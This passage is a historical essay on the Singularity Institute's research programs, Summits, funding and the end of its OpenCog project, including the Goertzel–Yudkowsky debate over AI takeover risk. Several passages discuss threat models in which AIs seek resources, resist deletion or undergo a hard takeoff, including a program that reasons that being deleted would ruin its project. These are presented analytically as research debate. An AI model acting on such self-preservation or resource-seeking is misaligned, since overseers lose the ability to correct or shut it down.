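de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that for one important kind of agent no such probabilities are low enough. He made three assumptions:

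- The agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and a program can calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities.
- The agent values only its own perceptions, meaning the data it receives.
- There is no limit to how much value it can receive, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee more than any given amount.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of every policy the agent could follow is either infinite or undefined. If there is also no limit to how bad things can get, in the same computable sense, the expected value is always undefined. The agent then cannot use expected value to choose between policies, and no finite amount of experience will change this.

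The proof starts with B(*n*), the largest number that any of the first *n* programs produces. No program can calculate an upper limit for B, because another program could then use that limit to produce a number above it. So B(*n*) exceeds every computable function of *n* infinitely often. De Blanc matched these numbers with environments that fit everything the agent has seen and pay out at least that much. A program can calculate a lower limit for each environment's probability *p*, and therefore an upper limit for 1/*p*. The payout exceeds that upper limit infinitely often, and each time it does, the environment adds at least *p* × 1/*p* = 1 to the total, so the total never converges.

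The 2009 paper extends *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), which proved a similar result for an agent that makes a single query to its environment. The extension covers agents that act and observe repeatedly, as any real AI would.

De Blanc considered the second assumption the most questionable. It is like supposing that a person cares about seeing that their family is well, not about the family itself. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer applies, but a finite answer still isn't guaranteed. He also suggested considering fewer environments or using a value function that no program can compute. The simplest solution was to put a limit on value, which guarantees that the total exists, but an agent close to its limit will hardly care whether it saves a thousand more lives or a million.

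A limit does not guarantee that there is a best policy, either. Suppose pressing a button at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t* and never pressing it is worth 0. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar case and rules it out by requiring values to be continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value.

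### Forecasts from a user's own beliefs

The third project was The Uncertain Future, a website that used probabilities supplied by the user to calculate when human-level AI might arrive. According to the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a note that accompanies the code, Steve Rayhawk, Salamon and five others did most of the development at the Institute in the summer of 2008. The Institute announced the website's release in December 2009.

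*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) criticized futurists for usually telling one detailed story. Psychologists had found that even experts place too much confidence in specific, easily pictured scenarios. If a forecast has five independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the full story has only a 33 percent chance of coming true, even though every step in it is the most likely one.

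The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* described a four-part questionnaire. Users first estimated whether human-level AI was possible, then how long it would take if nothing unusual happened. They then considered how a nuclear war or other catastrophe might interrupt research, and how boosting human intelligence might speed it up. For each quantity, such as the computing power needed to simulate a brain, they gave a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. They could also consult experts' estimates on subjects they knew little about.

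The software combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayesian network, a model in which the chance that one thing changes at any moment can depend on the state of others. Each run ended when it reached human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. The site was probably most useful for letting two users who disagreed about the date compare their answers and find which belief caused the disagreement.

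The main flaw of The Uncertain Future, which its developers admitted in the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, was that it treated a user's uncertainties as independent. If brain simulation needs both fast computers and good scanners, and each has a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2040, the site would put the chance of both at 25 percent. But someone who has underestimated technological progress in general has probably underestimated both. If the two always arrive together, the chance that both are ready by 2040 is 50 percent, and so is the chance that neither is. The site therefore gave too little weight to very early and very late dates, even though it was meant to make people take extreme outcomes seriously.

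The other 2009 papers were "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" and "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence", which Shulman and other contributors presented at an Asia-Pacific conference in October.

### The Singularity Summits

The Institute started the Summit at Stanford in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It held the next three in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, which would have paid for nearly seven months of the Fellows program at its 2011 rate. Entry was free until 2008, when the Institute began to charge registration fees and accept sponsors, according to *SIAI*. The 2009 Summit was larger than the 2008 Summit. Recordings of the Summits reached a far bigger audience than the events did.

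Some of the talks presented serious research. In his 2007 paper on self-improving AI, Omohundro argued that resources and protection from attack help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might all seek them. Shulman and Armstrong later used this argument. At the 2009 Summit, Yudkowsky spoke about biases and very large risks, Salamon gave two talks on the intelligence explosion and the value of research into it, and Goertzel discussed virtual pets and robot children as routes to beneficial AGI.

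The Summit was more like a trade show than an academic workshop. Before Salamon's talk *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the host promoted a genome-sequencing company that was sponsoring the event and asked people to write down how they had heard about it. The Summit was well suited to one of the Institute's broad aims, which staff described to Karnofsky in 2011 as "evangelism", meaning getting more people interested and preparing to recruit a team to build Friendly AI.

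The Summit was mainly publicity, which the Institute hoped would bring in donors and recruits. Ticket sales did not pay for research in these years, since the Summit first made a surplus in 2010. Its value as an endorsement was also limited. Karnofsky noted that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few explicitly backed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

### What became of the eight areas

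The work outside OpenCog contributed more to area 3 of the written program, on ethics, than to any of the other seven areas. The two papers on machine ethics belong in area 3. Shulman's paper on arms control does too, because the plan included game theory about deploying AGI safely. But the Institute published no mathematical version of CEV. In area 1, de Blanc's theorem was an advance in decision theory, but it doesn't address how to keep an AI's goals stable. In 2011 staff told Karnofsky that goal stability was still one of the main questions.

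OpenCog's work on probabilistic logic and program learning covered area 8. Area 7 was to include a comparison of AGI designs. Nobody seems to have made one, although Rayhawk and de Blanc had worked on a review of the AGI literature by early 2011. Area 2 was to include a theory of how an infant AGI develops. Goertzel's talk about robot children touched on this area, but the Institute's 2009 papers included no such theory.

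No results are known from areas 4, 5 and 6 in these years. There is no sign that the Institute adapted Lojban, translated the Mizar library, wrote a programming language with proofs of correctness or ran ethics tests in AGISim. Forecasting received more attention than any of these, though it had no area of its own. A visiting student could help with a forecasting website or a conference paper over a summer, but a provably correct operating system would have needed a paid engineering team for years.

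## The disagreement over building AGI and the end of the program

Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had backed OpenCog, handed the Institute over to Michael Vassar in early 2009. Vassar came from a music-licensing company and had supported the Institute since its founding. In February he described his plans to supporters in MIRI's *Introducing Myself*. He wanted to build on the Summit and publish more research on the safety of advanced AI, like Yudkowsky's two chapters on global risk. He also mentioned a study of expert opinion on AI, grants for outside scholars such as Shane Legg, and the forecasting software that became The Uncertain Future. He did not mention Goertzel or OpenCog, although Emerson had announced the OpenCog project to supporters a year earlier.

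In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that the Institute's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" after the handover. The Institute then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. After "a bit of delay" he gave up the title of Director of Research because he no longer had any research there to direct.

The dates of his tenure are less certain. Goertzel connected the title with the OpenCog funding, which would put its start in 2008, but Emerson's conference announcement had already used it in August 2007. The Institute still used it for him at the October 2009 Summit. By October 2010 he was an adviser, and *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed him as one in June 2011. He held the title for at least two years, and probably for some months after the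 Institute had lost interest in the project that justified it.

### What the title meant

According to an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, Goertzel was responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division. But in 2010 he said he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. He said people had occasionally discussed working in a more unified way, but nothing came of it, which he considered normal for a small start-up.

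Institute insiders played the appointment down further in comments on LessWrong. According to one comment, Goertzel never drew a salary and had long opposed the Institute's ideas, and Emerson had merely thought it would be good to fund one of his projects. According to another, the Institute made a professor Director of Research to gain credibility after critics complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, and nothing much changed. In a third, an insider was willing to call the appointment a mistake on Emerson's part.

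All of this fits Goertzel's statement that he directed only OpenCog. The disagreement is about why he had the title, and the people who commented on this had reason by then to distance the Institute from him. The lack of a salary doesn't mean the job was nominal, since he led a project on which the Institute employed two programmers. The written program also relied heavily on methods he was using at Novamente. He probably had more influence over the Institute's research plans than over its other staff's work.

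It still seems odd that an organization worried about unsafe AGI would give this title to somebody building one. In January 2005, Yudkowsky had written that if Goertzel's Novamente project ever crossed the finish line, "we all die". One explanation, offered in a later comment, was that the commenter and Goertzel each thought the other mostly harmless. Asked whether this meant that Goertzel was thinking sanely about the risk or simply couldn't build an AGI, the Institute's side answered that he couldn't build one.

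### The Scary Idea

The two men argued in public while the Institute was still funding OpenCog. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on September 30, 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) described realizing in 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous. He had had careful arguments for accepting the risk. He decided that the only rule that would have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew that doing so was safe.

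Goertzel replied amicably in the comments that this was ordinary theoretical research and he was glad people were doing both theory and practice. If a practical team such as OpenCog's made a breakthrough, he said, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to advise on what to do next. His answer depended on there being time for advice after the breakthrough.

By 2010 the tone was worse. Commenters on Goertzel's blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He responded with a long post about what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. He had never found a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises that he had often heard:

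1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could rapidly come to have little respect for the real ones.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to be fatal unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

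Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If "fairly likely" means 60 percent and "highly likely" means 90 percent, the third and fourth premises put the chance of extinction through a hard takeoff at 54 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require a nearly certain takeoff or other routes to disaster. A chance of extinction below 90 percent can still be a good reason to stop.

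#### Random minds

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but wasn't convinced, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He made a better objection in a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He considered random minds irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it carefully. He recalled that Anna Salamon had used the random-mind argument in a class he co-taught at Rutgers University in 2010, and that when he challenged it, she fell back on the point that any risk of extinction calls for great caution.

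This defeats the argument as he remembered her giving it, but not Yudkowsky's 2008 version, which was that the target is small. Good intentions help a designer hit a small target only if the designer knows what different designs do. Without that knowledge, a designer who isn't choosing at random can still choose a harmful design.

#### Fragile values

Goertzel doubted that human value was fragile. It has changed throughout history, already takes many forms, and would go on changing along with AGI.

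Goertzel and Yudkowsky seem to have meant different things by "fragile". Goertzel was asking whether human values survive change, which they obviously have, while Yudkowsky was asking whether a nearly correct copy of them would lead to a nearly good future. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that had every human value except our dislike of boredom. Such an AI might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. The historical changes Goertzel had in mind are weak evidence about a machine that might lack this dislike, because they all happened in human brains, which kept it throughout.

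*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) later drew on moral psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Goertzel already agreed. He thought people hold their values mainly as habits and feelings that they can't put into words, so he wanted to teach values to an AGI by living with it. That left open how anyone would check that the AGI had learned them.

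#### Takeoff

Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He thought it was very unlikely to happen before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual.

That would at least give people a warning. He wanted humanity to use the warning to decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. But in the same post he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, pausing was never really an option. Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff, which he made at length against Robin Hanson, is mostly about what happens after an AI becomes good at improving itself, so gradual progress to that point doesn't refute it.

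#### What a superintelligence would want

Goertzel had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it was. He expected researchers to learn which features mattered by experimenting with early systems.

Muehlhauser asked Goertzel to consider a vastly superhuman machine whose goal is to turn every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the machine would keep that goal, since giving it up would be a bad way to achieve it. Goertzel suspected that such a machine was impossible. Working towards explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so he expected any real mind to run partly on implicit processes and to drift away from goals that stupid. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he called this the "Interdependency Thesis", meaning that in practice a system's intelligence has a lot to do with its goals. He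 was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "orthogonality thesis" holds that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be.

That an outcome is possible in principle is a weak basis for predicting it. But drift is not very reassuring either, because a mind that drifts away from the Mickey Mouse goal might also drift away from kindness, unless there is some reason to expect it to end up kind. Goertzel's reason was that the Mickey Mouse goal is "out of sync with the Cosmos", and he admitted that he couldn't yet make this precise.

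They also disagreed about Omohundro's argument that AIs with very different goals might all seek resources and protection. Goertzel thought this likely only if something like natural selection had shaped the AIs. Muehlhauser answered that the ability to plan was enough. He seems right, because a program in charge of a ten-year project can work out that being deleted in year two would ruin the project, however the program was made. Goertzel's complaint about Bostrom's wording was fairer, since a strategy that helps with a "wide range" of goals need not help with nearly all of them, and the goals people give AIs might be among the exceptions.

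### How much proof is enough?

Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. He argued that a proof about a mathematical computer might not hold for a real one, because scientists may revise the physical laws that govern it. He considered Friendliness too vague to state as the exact goal that a theorem needs, and he thought CEV was science fiction. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched one possible exception, a self-modifying design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

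The point about physics is weak because it applies equally to the bridges in Yudkowsky's comparison. The other two points are serious. The Institute itself had called formally defining ethical behavior a hard research problem.

But Yudkowsky may have wanted less than Goertzel supposed. In the comments on the 2008 post, Legg argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He therefore preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one built without regard for safety, which almost certainly would. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a plan *known* to have a 1 percent chance of success counts as a design for Friendly AI, though not a very good one. He said people should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9 percent certain, since it raises their chances tenfold. Nesov objected only to plans that nobody has grounds to give any chance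 of success. Yudkowsky praised the reply and joked that somebody was channeling him.

On this reading, the demand is for well-founded odds, and experiments are one way to get them. That brings Yudkowsky closer to Goertzel, who wanted to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. They still disagree about whether people can learn enough from weak AGIs about strong ones before those arrive. Legg partly supported Goertzel, warning that anybody who works on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness and AGI design could not be separated: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

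Goertzel's last argument was that waiting would do harm. People die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. Close to 60 million people died in 2010, out of nearly 7 billion. If AGI would have ended all death immediately, roughly 8 percent of the people then alive would have died because of a ten-year delay. Counting only people alive in 2010, the delay would still have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. Someone who accepts the Scary Idea would expect a much larger reduction if the time went into successful safety work, but someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent, or that ten years of theory would achieve nothing, should side with Goertzel.

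The risk remained in dispute. Goertzel asked the Institute to renounce the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel strongly believed that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he acknowledged that he could fully argue only that this was plausible.

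### Why the program ended

The dates don't support the view that this argument alone ended the program. Yudkowsky's warning about Novamente came two years before Goertzel had the title. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* carries an endorsement by Goertzel from his time at Webmind, so each man had known the other's ideas for years. Goertzel also recalled having the same dispute with Emerson, and later with Vassar and Yudkowsky, all well before 2010. If he remembered correctly, Emerson shared the worry and funded OpenCog anyway.

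The change of leadership fits the dates much better. Support shrank when Vassar took over, Goertzel himself connected the two events, and Vassar's first message left out OpenCog. Vassar's reasons are less clear. He may have judged the project dangerous, or thought that papers and recruitment were a better use of a small budget. Salamon's emphasis on "non-dangerous" theory in her December 2009 call for Visiting Fellows suggests that safety concerns had some influence by then. In October 2010 Goertzel wrote that the Institute's researchers avoided practical AGI work because of the Scary Idea, but this was his interpretation of their motives, written during a quarrel.

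The Institute's official purpose changed more slowly. Its tax filings for 2007 to 2009 included developing AGI in the mission, while those from 2010 on referred to developing the *theory* of safe AI. The new wording reflected a real narrowing of focus, but support had already shrunk by then, and the Institute had in practice made the decision the year before.

The remaining possible explanation is money. The Institute ran a deficit in 2008, which would have given any new president a reason to cut something. But the deficit does not explain why the Institute cut OpenCog in particular, since it started the Visiting Fellows program in 2009. A theft of $118,803 does not explain the cuts either, because the Institute discovered it in November 2009, months after the cuts began.

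Judging by its later budgets, the Institute could probably have paid a programmer or two again if it had wanted to. In early 2011, staff told GiveWell (2011) that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Four full-time salaries came to about $226,000 and the Fellows program to about $180,000, which together made up roughly four-fifths of all spending.

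The program most likely ended because a new president with different priorities took over the Institute when it was short of money, and dropped OpenCog, a project that few of the Institute's researchers had believed in. The safety argument made OpenCog easy to drop and gave the Institute a reason not to return to it.

### Where the two sides stand now

The Institute, now MIRI, has moved much further from building AI. MIRI (2023) announced that public communication had replaced technical research as its top priority, and it now calls for a halt to frontier AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. This is a stronger claim than the one Goertzel had called scary. Goertzel, who is still developing OpenCog's successor, replied that autumn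 in "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". He again denied that intelligence and values are independent in practice, and argued that open, decentralized development is the better way to a benevolent AGI. In 2012 he had told Muehlhauser that starting a project takes only a rough intuition, but stopping someone else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria.
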